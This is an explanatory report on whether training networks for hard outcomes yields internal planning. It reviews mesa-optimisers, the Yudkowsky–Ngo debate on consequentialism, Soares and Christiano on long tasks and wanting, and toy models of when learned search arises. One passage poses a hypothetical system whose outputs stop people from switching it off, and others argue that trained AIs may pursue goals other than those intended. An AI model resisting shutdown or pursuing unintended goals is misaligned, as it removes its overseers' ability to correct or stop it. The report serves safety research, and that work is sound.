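# Does training neural networks for hard outcomes produce internal planning?

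## What the question asks

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the output. To set the weights, engineers start with random values, define a measure of how well the network does, and run a training procedure that adjusts the weights to improve that measure. Nobody writes the resulting program line by line, and it is very hard to read. Its makers can know that it wins at chess or steers a machine through a building without knowing how it does so.

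A neural network trained to achieve difficult results might plan, meaning that it predicts where its possible actions lead and chooses among them by those predictions. Or it might have learned, over a great deal of training, which action suits which situation, and produce that action without predicting anything. Researchers disagree about which of these such training tends to produce, and the disagreement matters for safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) warned in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a network running its own search could take extreme actions well outside anything its programmers intended.

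### How the training works

The usual training procedure is gradient descent. For every weight, it calculates whether a small increase would make the network's error larger or smaller. It then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this, often millions of times. Each update is θ ← θ − α∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights, L for the error, ∇L for the list of how much the error changes with each weight, and α for a small step size. The rule contains no term for how a network arrives at its output, so it does not favor a network that plans over one that does not if their errors are the same.

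In reinforcement learning, the network acts and receives a number called the reward. Training then makes the actions that went with high reward more likely. An outcome reward scores only the final result. For example, a robot might get one point for reaching the right room and nothing for any particular turn on the way. If it arrives after twelve turns, the simplest methods raise the probability of all twelve, including the pointless ones. These methods need many trips to separate the useful turns from the pointless ones, which over thousands of trips occur about as often in failures as in successes.

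A policy is the mapping from what a system observes to what it does. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes it as π(u | x), the probability of action u in state x, and notes that a policy can be as simple as a lookup table or can involve an explicit search. So we can't conclude from a good policy alone whether the system plans. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, which might produce one chess move or, in a language model, one token (a word or a piece of a word). A system that makes twenty moves runs at least twenty forward passes, and it could plan within one of them or across several.

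### Two robots and a closed door

Suppose two robots are trained to reach any room in an office building. At the start of each trip, a robot receives the name of a room. At the end, it gets a reward of 1 if it has reached that room and 0 if it hasn't. Both robots finish training with perfect scores.

The first robot has stored a turn for each combination of place and destination. For "lobby, going to the library", the stored turn is east. The second robot has a map. In the lobby, it uses the map to trace the route from each turn to its end. The east corridor reaches the library in four moves and the west corridor in nine, so it also turns east, and an observer would see no difference between the two robots' behaviour.

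Now someone shuts a fire door two moves down the east corridor. Neither robot has this information, so both drive east and stop at the door. The second robot deletes that connection from its map and runs its predictions again. The shortest remaining route is eleven moves, two back and nine round the west side, so it turns round. The first robot's stored response for that spot is to go forward, so it keeps pushing against the door until more training changes the response, which may take many failed trips and some lucky wandering.

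This is the standard way to show the difference, but it doesn't always work. If doors had often been shut during training, the first robot would have a stored response for a shut door too, and would turn round as promptly as the second. The two behave differently only when training has not given the first robot a suitable response.

A trained network is also unlikely to be a literal table with a separate entry for every situation. A building with 20 junctions, 30 rooms and 10 doors, each open or shut, has 20 × 30 × 2¹⁰ = 614,400 different situations. A network can learn rules that cover many of these at once, such as heading for the side of the building where the target room is and following the wall when something is in the way. A rule like that might get the robot past a shut door it had never encountered, without using a map. Such a rule is called a learned heuristic, meaning a learned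 mapping from situation to action that works without computing the action's consequences when it is used. Good learned heuristics can produce behavior that looks a lot like planning, so researchers have had to design tests to distinguish the two.

The second robot does outcome-directed planning, meaning that some computation inside it predicts the results of possible actions and selects an action because of its predicted result. This requires a world model, which is information about how the robot's actions change its surroundings (in this case, the map). A world model alone is not enough, because a network could contain an excellent map of the building, left over from another part of its training, and still choose its turns by habit.

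### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that an AI system "pursues a goal" may mean any of three things.

They may mean that its outputs reliably bring about some outcome. Both robots pass this test while the door is open. A bottle cap passes it too, and Hubinger and colleagues use the cap to show how easy the test is to pass. The cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap does no searching itself. Hubinger and colleagues therefore separate what a system is optimised for, its purpose, from what it optimises for, if anything. They also point out that any system can be described as maximising something, since one can always define the objective as "behave exactly as this system behaves". So describing a network's behaviour as the pursuit of an outcome can be useful for predicting it, but doesn't establish what is going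 on inside the network.

Internal planning may mean that a system internally predicts outcomes and uses those predictions to choose what to do. This is outcome-directed planning, the subject of this report. It is close to what Hubinger and colleagues call an optimiser, a system that searches internally through a space of options for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. But their definition also covers a program that searches through possible readings of a blurred road sign for the most likely one, even though that program doesn't predict the result of any action.

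Or they may mean that the system has lasting goals, which are preferences about outcomes that it keeps across tasks and prompts (the text a user gives a language model). The robot with the map has no such goals. Each job supplies a destination, and the robot doesn't keep it as a goal when the next job arrives. A car's navigation system also plans routes without having any preference about where the car ends up.

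The middle claim, about planning, does not imply the other two. If the second robot's map contains a mistake, the robot can plan carefully and still end up in the wrong room, so planning does not guarantee the outcome. The navigation system shows that planning does not require lasting goals either. It is equally unsafe to infer planning from either of the other two claims. The robot with stored turns gets reliable results without planning. If those turns also always took it past the charging point, whatever room it was meant to reach, it would look from outside as if it had a standing preference for a full battery, though the robot never compares a full battery with an empty one. Whether to call that a lasting goal is partly a matter of definition. Hubinger and colleagues assume for their purposes that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they admit in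 a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

The claims may still be related. There are serious arguments that only planning can reliably bring about some hard outcomes, and that systems good at planning will tend to acquire lasting goals. Each argument needs its own evidence. Someone who watches an AI system finish a difficult project and concludes that it wants things has made two inferences, one from success to planning and another from planning to lasting goals.

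### Built-in search and learned search

Some AI systems certainly plan, because programmers wrote the planning into them. The best-known case is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that beat the leading chess, shogi and Go software in 2017. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The programmers built a tree search around this network. The search plays out moves and replies on an internal board according to the rules of the game, applies the network to the positions it reaches, and explores the promising lines further. AlphaZero then plays the move that the search has explored most. AlphaZero as a whole therefore looks ahead by design. The open question is whether anything similar happens inside a network that has no such search around it.

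Hubinger and colleagues drew this contrast using TreeQN, a system whose designers built in a tree search over a learned internal representation of future states. They wrote that one could imagine an ordinary network, trained only to estimate the value of each action, learning to run a similar algorithm if it was expressive enough. This was conjecture in 2019, though they cited work in which recurrent networks (which carry information from one step to the next) had learned optimisation algorithms through training. The literature calls a network that has learned to run such an algorithm a mesa-optimiser or, more plainly, a learned optimiser.

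The reinforcement learning term "model-free" can mislead here because it has two meanings. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) uses it for the same distinction as the one between the two robots. Model-free methods cache responses from past experience, while model-based methods use a world model to simulate possible futures at the moment of decision. More often, "model-free" describes the training algorithm. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes a model-free algorithm as one that does not attempt to learn a model of the environment and looks for good policies by trial and error. The network it trains may still contain a model. The algorithm changes weights in whatever way raises reward, so if a map and a search would raise reward, it may build them even though no one specified either.

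Training for hard outcomes seems to have produced internal planning in at least one case. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained by a model-free method on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They report the first evidence from a network's internal workings that a model-free agent can learn to plan. So we should not use the label "model-free" to decide what a trained network does.

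### Between planning and habit

The two robots stand at the ends of a range, and real systems can fall anywhere along it.

A third robot might predict only as far as the next junction and then use a stored estimate of how far that junction is from the library. It plans one step ahead and relies on habit for the rest of the route. The more steps it predicts, the less it relies on the stored estimate. Human chess players do much the same when they calculate a few moves ahead and then judge the resulting position by feel.

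Look-ahead is weaker still. It is an internal representation of future states or actions that affects the present choice. Suppose a robot's internal activity already encodes that it will turn left at the third junction, and the robot moves to the left side of the corridor because of this. It need not have compared the left turn with any other. Evidence that a network represents its own future actions is therefore evidence of look-ahead, but is not enough to establish planning.

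The successor representation is another intermediate form. For each turn, the robot stores how often it can expect to visit each place afterwards, usually with later visits counting for less, instead of storing the turn to take or a map. The value of a turn is then V(turn) = Σ M(turn, place) × R(place), where M is the stored expectation and R is the place's current value. Suppose the stored figures for turning east are 0.8 for the library and 0.1 for the print room, and those for turning west are 0.1 and 0.7. If the library is worth 1 and the print room 0, east scores 0.8 and west 0.1. If those values are swapped, east scores 0.1 and west 0.7, so the robot switches to west at once, without retraining or simulating a route.

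But if the fire door is shut, the stored 0.8 is wrong. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) explains that the successor representation adapts quickly when rewards change but slowly when the consequences of actions change, because it stores those consequences. Early experiments that looked for planning in animals changed only the rewards, and according to *Predictive representations* (2024), their results fit the successor representation as well as they fit model-based control.

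Planning can also happen before a decision is needed. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes decision-time planning from background planning. In an example of background planning, a robot could spend the night simulating trips on its map, write the best turn for each situation into a table, and use only the table during the day. Its daytime behaviour would be habit, but earlier planning would have produced those habits. If the robot were told in the evening that a fire door was shut, its table would be right by morning, but if it were told at noon, it would still drive into the door that afternoon because it would not plan again until night.

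Animals seem to go through something similar. Their goal-directed behaviour becomes habitual with repetition, and *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* describes this well-known shift as not yet fully understood. In one influential account, by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues, the brain relies on whichever system, planning or habit, gives the more reliable estimates. That favours planning after moderate training or on complex tasks, but habit after extensive training, because the habit system's stored estimates have had time to settle. Brains may well have separate machinery for the two kinds of control, so finding out whether artificial networks make the same shift over long training requires studying those networks directly.

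Training can be seen as a form of compiling. Gradient descent searches for good weights by adjusting them step by step to reduce the error, so a network full of heuristics contains the results of a search without performing one. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, though they warn that the analogy does not hold up under close scrutiny. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that evolution selected. Humans do that too, but they also run goal-directed searches in their brains, which lets them do things that are entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers.

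Would training for hard outcomes produce networks more like the plants or more like the humans? Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that only a system that in effect searches for actions by their results can reach sufficiently hard outcomes, so training hard enough for them will tend to produce such a system. Hubinger and colleagues think a trained network may or may not contain such a search, depending on the task and the training method. A third view is that training mostly produces a large collection of responses tied to particular contexts, and that any goals the system appears to pursue come from its prompt.

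## The case that hard outcomes demand planning

Yudkowsky defended his view in September 2021, in a written conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moderated. Ngo had suggested that an AI system might understand the world much better than people do and still be far less "agentic", by which he meant, roughly, having large-scale aims and being able to pursue them over long periods. People could then use it for difficult research before anyone built a more dangerous system. Ngo and Yudkowsky spent much of two sessions on whether training is likely to produce such a system. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely, because he believed difficult research and pursuing aims draw on the same abilities.

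He was answering Ngo's questions and asked readers not to present any single answer as his main argument. His term, "consequentialism", covers anything that in effect selects actions by their results. Outcome-directed planning is narrower, because it has to happen inside the system. His argument is much stronger for consequentialism than for outcome-directed planning.

### The argument in numbered premises

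Applied to neural networks, the argument runs like this:

1. Reaching a hard outcome takes a plan, meaning a series of actions and responses that leads through time to that outcome. Whatever produces a working plan is in effect selecting actions by their results.
2. The world is too complicated for any manageable book of rules to contain the right action for every situation.
3. Hard problems contain many subproblems.
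4. A set of overlapping patterns can solve many subproblems at once, and training tends to arrive at such patterns before it arrives at a separate solution for each subproblem.
5. For hard outcomes, those patterns include predicting the results of possible actions and choosing by the predictions.

So training a network hard enough for hard outcomes will tend to produce planning inside it. Yudkowsky argued for the first four premises. He didn't state the fifth separately, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. He came closest to stating the conclusion in his next conversation with Ngo. He said humans would not map out possible futures and choose actions by their predicted outcomes if optimising hard for outcomes did not produce that kind of thinking.

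To explain the first premise, Yudkowsky asked people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that has no mind and gives only outputs that will in fact lead to more paperclips later. Its outputs would still include steps that stop people from switching it off, if those steps lead to more paperclips. In symbols, an action a has a result R(a), the result has a score S(R(a)), and the task is to find an a for which S(R(a)) is high. A person might do this by thinking and the time machine does it by magic, but the actions they arrive at could be the same. When Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about the plans it gives out, Yudkowsky compared this to asking for "nonwet water".

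Ngo proposed that a mind might have "obedience" as its rough goal as naturally as making paperclips. Yudkowsky responded by asking why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. His answer was that even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour in complicated surroundings. Someone who writes rules for an official must foresee each situation and work out what the official should do in it, whereas an official who understands the goal can work that out on the spot.

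If the robots' office building had 30 doors instead of 10, a complete table would grow from 614,400 entries to about 644 billion. The robot with a map would need only 20 more facts, one for each new door, because it works out the effects of any combination when it meets one.

Yudkowsky used cars to illustrate how patterns carry over. He said that a system trained to drive red cars very well could also drive blue cars, perhaps after a few alterations, even if no blue car appeared in training. Steering and braking are the same for both, so training would arrive at very similar patterns. He thought that proving theorems, designing machines and outwitting people also have much more in common than they appear to. Ngo asked why general planners should be common among the systems that would score well in training. Yudkowsky replied that it depends on how hard one optimises, and that shared patterns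 are an easy way to solve many subproblems.

### From the plan to the planner

The first premise is close to true by definition. A plan that works in difficult circumstances is very unlikely to be an accident, so something must have selected it for its results. But the training process may have done the selecting, as it did for the robot with stored turns, so a network that outputs a plan does not necessarily plan internally.

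Yudkowsky called a cat a "baby consequentialist" because it ends up with a mouse from many different starting positions. Ngo asked which part of the cat was responsible for this. Yudkowsky replied that after a failed pounce, little pieces all over the cat's brain may adjust, and that the cat later looks up the adjusted patterns. The lookups all point towards catching the mouse because past successes and failures shaped them. He granted that this makes it harder to find the parts of the brain that are running a search at that moment. Humans do more explicit searching, which he gave as part of the reason they have spaceships and cats don't.

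A cat like that is a consequentialist in his sense, even though it works largely by learned heuristics. Soares accepted this in his notes on the conversation, where he placed the consequentialism "in the plan, not the cognition". He imagined a company-founding plan that succeeds almost every time someone carries it out. Such a plan must include ways of noticing what competitors do and correcting for it, whoever or whatever wrote it. Soares considered this enough to make the plan alarming, because the same corrections could serve a bad goal as well as a good one. His argument doesn't settle whether the network that produced the plan predicted anything.

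The case therefore depends on the shared patterns, and there is a decent general argument that training favours them. Suppose a network has 100 weights, each with 10 possible values, and that one solution works whenever 20 particular weights are right, while another needs 30. The remaining weights can take any value, so 10⁸⁰ settings contain the first solution and 10⁷⁰ contain the second. A search that starts from a random setting is more likely to find the first, which is ten billion times as common. Real training isn't a random draw, but the same reasoning suggests that it will often find one compact solution rather than a large collection of separate ones.

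This supports the fourth premise much more than the fifth. "Follow the wall when something is in the way" is also a shared pattern that handles any shut door in any corridor, takes up very little space, and involves no prediction. Storing a rough distance from each junction to the library doesn't involve prediction either. A preference for compact solutions would disfavour a table of 644 billion turns, but it could easily favour the wall-following rule over a map and a search.

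Training favours planning when obstacles vary and scoring is strict. Suppose a robot that follows the wall reaches the library in 30 moves when the east corridor is shut. If the reward is 1 for arriving at all, it earns as much as a robot that plans with a map. If the robot must arrive within 15 moves, following the wall fails, but the robot with the map needs 11 more moves from the door and arrives in time. Even then, training might only add a habit of taking the west corridor when the east one is shut, which also gets the robot there. Such habits stop being enough when obstacles keep turning up in new combinations and the time limit leaves no slack. How difficult a task looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to whether it favours planning.

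Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a paraphrased conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, comes closer to defending the missing premise. Wentworth says that consequentialism is a relatively simple and effective process for accomplishing goals, so things that accomplish goals efficiently tend to approximate it. That may be true of the search procedure, which a programmer can write in a few lines, but the procedure is useless without a world model, and a model of a hospital or a market is complex. The claim is more persuasive for a network that has already learned a good model for some other purpose, because it would only need to add the search.

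Soares has given another reason to expect planning at the moment of action. If a biologist planned ten experiments with five possible results each, and tried to write down in advance what she would do after every possible series of results, she would have to consider 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, series. Some might require ideas she doesn't yet have. It is far less work to run the experiments and think about the results that actually occur. This argument rules out a complete script written in advance, but not a network of learned heuristics, which also waits for each result before it responds. Such a network has trouble when a result is so new that nothing in its training supplied a suitable response, which happens more often in research than in driving to the library.

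Yudkowsky's claim was about what the first methods to work would be likely to produce. When Ngo summarised him as holding that an AI able to solve difficult tasks "will need" a very general search, Yudkowsky objected that very little is necessary across all the systems one could design. He thought it possible that a shallow system could prove an important theorem such as the ABC conjecture, using a huge memory for patterns in proofs and a very deep search. Among the more plausible ways he might be wrong, he listed that gradient descent's "zillions of shallow patterns" could together form a system that designs microscopic machines and never learns about much else.

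GPT-3, the leading language model when he and Ngo spoke, looked to him like a mass of memorised shallow patterns. He suspected that gradient descent on large transformers (the kind of network behind GPT-3) would not produce deeper patterns, but added that he could be wrong. Transformers with further training have since handled much longer tasks than GPT-3 could, so either they acquired the deeper patterns or shallow ones can do more than he expected.

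### Ngo's objections

Ngo first objected that training determines how agentic a system becomes. Humans evolved under constant pressure to survive and compete with one another, so they are good at pursuing goals and, by comparison, poorly suited to science. A network trained to do mathematics or answer questions does not face that pressure. He therefore expected that AI systems could become better than people at science well before they became better at gaining power.

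Yudkowsky agreed with nearly all of this as a description of humans. But he replied that until Ngo knew what the science and the rest had in common, he would keep overestimating how far one could push the science alone. One thing they share is experiment. Designing an experiment means looking for a set-up whose consequences depend on which hypothesis is true, so it involves choosing an action by its predicted results.

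Ngo answered that this ability comes in degrees. An AI trained on experiments that last hours or days might reason very well over that span but not over a month. Yudkowsky thought the degree mattered less than what a system needs to have the ability at all. He compared it to a person in the sixteenth century who could make one mRNA vaccine, and who would then be most of the way to making a million. He also doubted that limits set by training would hold, recalling that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of roughly 380 tokens, could handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a factor of ten. The two nearly agreed about planning itself. An AI that designs a one-day experiment by predicting its results is already planning, and Ngo's objection concerns how far ahead it plans and what else it would use the ability for.

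His other objection was that the argument, if sound, ought to apply to tasks where it plainly doesn't. Wentworth had argued that most plans which would cure cancer involve gaining resources and power, so that a search for such a plan is dangerous even if the system only writes the plan down. In the comments on Raemon's dialogue, Ngo invited readers to replace "cure cancer" with other tasks:

- win a chess game against a grandmaster
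- write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics
- found a billion-dollar company
- cure cancer
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- take over the United States
- solve the problem of aligning AI with human aims
- take over the galaxy

He thought the argument clearly failed for chess, very likely failed for the poem and probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to concede that it held for the galaxy. The argument has the same form for every task on the list, so something about the tasks in between, such as founding a company or curing cancer, would have to explain why it starts to hold there.

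One commenter pointed out that chess programs search through actions and evaluate the consequences. Programmers had built search into the best chess programs of the time, so Ngo's example isn't evidence that a system can do a hard task well without planning. It does support Ngo's point that a system can excel at a hard task without becoming a dangerous agent.

The same commenter suggested that the danger grows with a task's difficulty and its entanglement with the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while running a company is hard and entangled with nearly everything. Ngo agreed that this made sense, but asked why the line should fall at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times as much. Another reply was that an AI able to outwit business competitors is close to noticing that it could outwit people in general. Others observed that a powerful,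 highly agentic system would seek resources even if its only task were to win at chess. As Ngo pointed out, this has little bearing on his question of how agentic the first system able to do the task would be.

Yudkowsky had already told Ngo that the question had no very simple answer, and that part of the difference lay in how general a system is, which depends on its ability to learn new subjects. Soares expected a fairly abrupt change when systems begin to make deep, coherent plans. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that plans with a large effect on the world require this kind of reasoning, but expected a smoother path to it. In a discussion of the debate with Yudkowsky, Shah predicted that heuristics would become less and less shallow until they amounted to the kind of planning Yudkowsky had in mind. If Shah is right, there may be no clear point at which planning begins,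 and we should expect to see systems that plan a little.

Nobody in these exchanges said how hard an outcome must be to require planning in terms an outsider could measure. This is a weakness because a defender of the argument can always reply that a system that succeeded without planning had not faced a hard enough outcome. Ngo raised a version of this complaint when he asked which new predictions the theory had got right. Yudkowsky offered a prediction about the future, that an AI trained until it solves lots of novel problems will tend to weigh outcomes by how much it values them, weigh possible futures by how likely they are, and use the product to divide limited resources between competing plans. He thought the best evidence so far came from familiar facts, such as that people want things and act on what they expect to happen.

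Ngo was not satisfied, and later compared the idea to George Soros's theory of reflexivity in markets. He wrote that he could not tell whether Yudkowsky's consequentialism was precise enough to make predictions. Yudkowsky's prediction does at least concern something researchers could look for inside a network. The mathematical results behind it, called coherence theorems, are about the pattern of a system's choices and need separate treatment.

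### Long tasks and wanting

In 2023, language models were poor at long projects, such as large and novel feats of engineering, and they didn't seem to want anything. Soares argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that these were more or less the same fact and would change together. He was replying to people who took the models' apparent lack of wants as evidence against the theorists who had predicted agents.

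He defined wanting by behaviour alone. An AI "wants" an outcome in this behaviourist sense if it brings that outcome about from a wide range of starting points and despite a wide variety of obstacles. Nobody would say this of a blender that blends apples, but if the blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals. Long projects keep running into problems that no one foresaw, and a system can finish one only if it keeps returning to the same target after each problem.

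Soares called the connection almost tautological, and as a statement about behaviour it nearly is. But he said he was making no claim about the AI's internal states, so his post can't establish that success at long tasks comes from planning. A large enough stock of learned responses to setbacks would also satisfy his definition, if such a thing is possible. He also claimed that the target an AI ends up pursuing need not be the one it was trained on. Humans, for example, want good meals and admiring friends, and these wants once led to more descendants. The invention of birth control made it clear that people were never steering towards having descendants.

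Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought that Soares had overstated the connection. If a system can say which action would maximise the expected amount of X, and can answer just as well when asked about Y, it is using a general skill at predicting consequences rather than pursuing X. Christiano noted that language models with suitable prompts already suggested ways round obstacles, and that a user could change what they aimed at by changing the prompt. In his view, the usual arguments about AI risk need a system whose aims people can't control in this way. He asked Soares for an example of a task that AI would be unable to do without wanting things, and said that the intuitions behind the claim seemed to be holding up poorly.

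Christiano still agreed with much of the case. He expected more powerful systems to be more likely to want things in the behaviourist sense, and he thought a system that gets high reward in many different contexts was particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. He disagreed with the special role that Soares gave to long tasks. But the question-answerer he imagined would be an excellent planner if it reached its answers by predicting what each action leads to. His objection therefore counts against the inference from long tasks to lasting goals, but not against the inference from hard outcomes to planning.

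In their 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to succeed at many hard tasks will strengthen whatever makes it persist with a problem and get past obstacles, until it behaves as though it wants things. Whether the AI feels anything doesn't matter to their argument. They also argue that the AI is unlikely to want what its makers intended. This version is less about time machines and more about training, which brings it closer to an argument about the inside of a network. It still assumes that training builds this kind of persistence as a general skill, and that a large set of separate habits could not produce it.

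### The example of human evolution

All these versions use humans as their main example. Natural selection favoured only the passing on of genes. It acted on creatures who, as Yudkowsky put it, ran around the savanna, but those creatures also went to the moon. No ancestor had more children because it could build rockets or nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky suggested that selection first favoured skills such as chipping neat flint handaxes and later, much more strongly, outwitting other humans. Outwitting others required people to model other minds, and they could then use the same ability on themselves and on problems that had never come up before.

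The obvious objection is that gradient descent differs from natural selection. Ngo pointed to what he called the genomic bottleneck. A human genome can't carry what the parents learned about the world, so each child has to learn it again, and evolution would have favoured creatures that could learn almost anything. Gradient descent writes what it finds directly into the weights, so a network can accumulate specific knowledge that evolution would have had to leave to a general learner. Yudkowsky called it indisputable that the bottleneck had made humans more agentic in Ngo's sense, and agreed that GPT-3 was very unlike anything natural selection had produced.

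Yudkowsky answered that the coherence that generalised in humans is simple, even though the brain is large, and that a simple pattern can carry over to situations that have little in common with those where it arose. If so, a different process that also works by small improvements could arrive at the same pattern without a bottleneck. The counting argument about 20 and 30 weights supports this, since it gives a separate reason to expect large networks to settle on compact solutions. Some people also doubt that the bottleneck was very tight, because much of the genome appears to be junk and could in principle have held more information. The usual reply is that useful DNA is harder to maintain than junk, because selection has to keep weeding out harmful mutations in it.

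Another difficulty with the example is that natural selection has optimised every living thing for the same outcome, and nearly all of them plan little or not at all. Yudkowsky mentioned that beavers build dams with specialised abilities, and that no animal evolved to smelt iron for better claws. He took this as a sign of how much general intelligence adds, but it is equally evidence that selection for outcomes has rarely produced it. People also can't learn much about the odds from their own existence, because only creatures that plan could ask about them, however many billions of species had evolved without planning.

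Yudkowsky's defence was that there is little other evidence. He told Ngo that natural selection and humans are the two major data points on general optimisation, and that people who decline to reason from them will end up relying on some other theory they haven't stated. That was a fair point in 2021, but the two data points are not independent, because natural selection produced humans.

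## The case that it depends on how the network is trained

Hubinger and colleagues agreed that difficult results take a lot of selection, but pointed out that training can either select finely tuned responses or produce a learned optimiser, a network that does some of the selecting itself each time it runs. Their 2019 paper describes which features of the task and the training method should make a learned optimiser more or less likely.

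"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that runs an internal search guided by an explicit objective. Gradient descent fits this definition, so the paper calls it the base optimiser and calls any learned optimiser it produces a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" being the opposite of "meta"). The definition is hard to apply to a trained network. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, co-author Evan Hubinger called optimisation notoriously difficult to define. The paper offers theory instead of examples, partly because there was no precise general definition to test a network against.

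Some tasks don't require search. For example, a network can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by learning a few simple rules. But Hubinger and colleagues suggested that to play chess well, a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, assuming reasonable limits on computation.

### Spreading training over many tasks

The paper explains the difference with a small mathematical model that measures selection in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidates, so 10 bits pick out one candidate in about a thousand, and 20 bits pick out one in about a million.

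Suppose a network has to deal with N tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits of selection in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Some of these can go towards building a search inside the network. A search that contributes x bits to each task costs f(x) bits of training to build. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning the network's responses directly, and the N tasks have to share them. They don't have to share the search, because the network can apply all x bits to whichever task it is facing. The selection behind each task is then

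(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training settles on the value of x that makes this largest, provided that f(x) is no more than P.

Suppose P = 1,000 bits and a 20-bit search takes f(20) = 600 bits to build. These invented numbers illustrate how the balance shifts.

| Number of tasks (N) | Bits per task, direct tuning only | Bits per task, with a 20-bit search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000/10 = 100 | 400/10 + 20 = 60 |
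| 30 | 1,000/30 ≈ 33.3 | 400/30 + 20 ≈ 33.3 |
| 100 | 1,000/100 = 10 | 400/100 + 20 = 24 |

With 10 tasks, building the search is a waste of training. With 100, direct tuning is spread so thinly that the search wins easily.

The break-even point is N = f(x)/x, here 600/20 = 30, which does not depend on P. If training supplied 10,000 bits instead of 1,000, direct tuning would still be better for 10 tasks, giving 1,000 bits per task against 960 with search. In this model, more training matters only until there is enough to build the search. After that, the variety of tasks determines which method is better. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that the answer depends on how hard one optimises, but on this model one could optimise very hard on a narrow set of tasks and produce only excellent habits, without search.

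The model also allows search to increase gradually. If each extra bit of search takes more bits to build than the one before, training should keep adding search until the next bit would take N bits to build. More varied tasks then justify a more powerful search, up to the limit of the network's computing power.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and its result depends mostly on two of them. One is that every task needs its own policy. If the 100 tasks fell into 10 families, and one policy solved everything in a family, there would in effect be only 10 tasks, and direct tuning would again do better. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N, the number of tasks, is vague for this reason, since an environment can be divided into tasks at different levels.

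The model also assumes that the number of bits needed to build a search hardly depends on N, on the grounds that search is much the same algorithm for every task. But a search also needs a world model, which may grow with the number of tasks. Suppose each new task added 20 bits to the world model, so that the total needed was 600 + 20N. The search would then supply 20 bits to each task but also use up 20 bits of training on each, so it would never recover the original 600, however many tasks there were. The argument therefore works best when one world model serves many tasks, as the rules of chess serve every position.

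Also, a bit of search is worth as much as a bit of training only if the search is accurate and optimizes for what training rewards.

### A map against a table

The paper's other main argument is that training tends to favour simpler solutions, and a search procedure can be much shorter than a full description of the behaviour it produces.

A hypothetical building has 25 rooms in a five-by-five grid, with 40 doorways between neighbouring rooms. Ten of the doorways have doors that may be open or shut. A robot that knows which doors are shut at the start of a trip, and may have to reach any room, faces 25 × 25 × 2¹⁰ = 640,000 combinations of current room, destination and door states. A complete table of which way to go needs an entry for each combination. Each entry picks one of four directions, which takes 2 bits, so the table takes 1.28 million bits.

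A map is much shorter than the table. Five bits are enough to name any of the 25 rooms, so listing the two rooms that each of the 40 doorways connects takes 400 bits. Marking the 10 doorways that have doors takes another 60. A programmer could write a shortest-route procedure with perhaps 250 characters, or 2,000 bits. Together, the map and procedure take about 2,500 bits, roughly one five-hundredth of the size of the table.

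Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a single task might be enough to produce a search if the preference for short solutions is strong enough. Spelling out every turn of one long maze could take more space than a general method for solving mazes, so training on that maze alone might produce a network that can solve any maze. By contrast, a network trained to label random noise has no pattern to compress, and a search would not help it.

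Nobody expects a network to store the complete table, so showing that the map and the search take less space than the table proves little. Suppose the robot instead stores a ranking of the exits for each combination of room and goal, and always takes the highest-ranked exit that is open. There are at most 24 ways to rank four exits, so each ranking fits into 5 bits. The 625 combinations therefore take 3,125 bits, only slightly more than the map and the search. The robot would sometimes walk into a dead end because of a shut door further on, but it could store some exceptions for the most common cases. It would also choose each move with a single look-up, whereas a search may have to go through most of the building first.

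*Inner search processes are not compute efficient* responds to the compression argument, mainly on the grounds of computing time. Programmers usually run out of patience before they run out of computer time, so they like short programs, and the shortest program that solves a problem exactly is often a search. An extreme example is sorting a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order, which takes a very short program but is hopelessly slow. Gradient descent works with a fixed amount of computation, in the essay's example at most 50 steps in a row with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. A search takes up some of that computation, which the network could have used for better heuristics. The essay concludes that gradient descent is much less likely to produce search than people tend to assume. It makes an exception for tasks such as mazes that change at random, which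 have few regularities and so may offer no shortcut for a heuristic to learn.

Hubinger and colleagues had expected such a conflict. They thought penalising long programs would favour learned search, while penalising slow ones would disfavour it, because training would then do more of the computation in advance and store the results. They also conjectured, speculatively, that the smallest circuit able to solve a problem can never be a learned optimiser.

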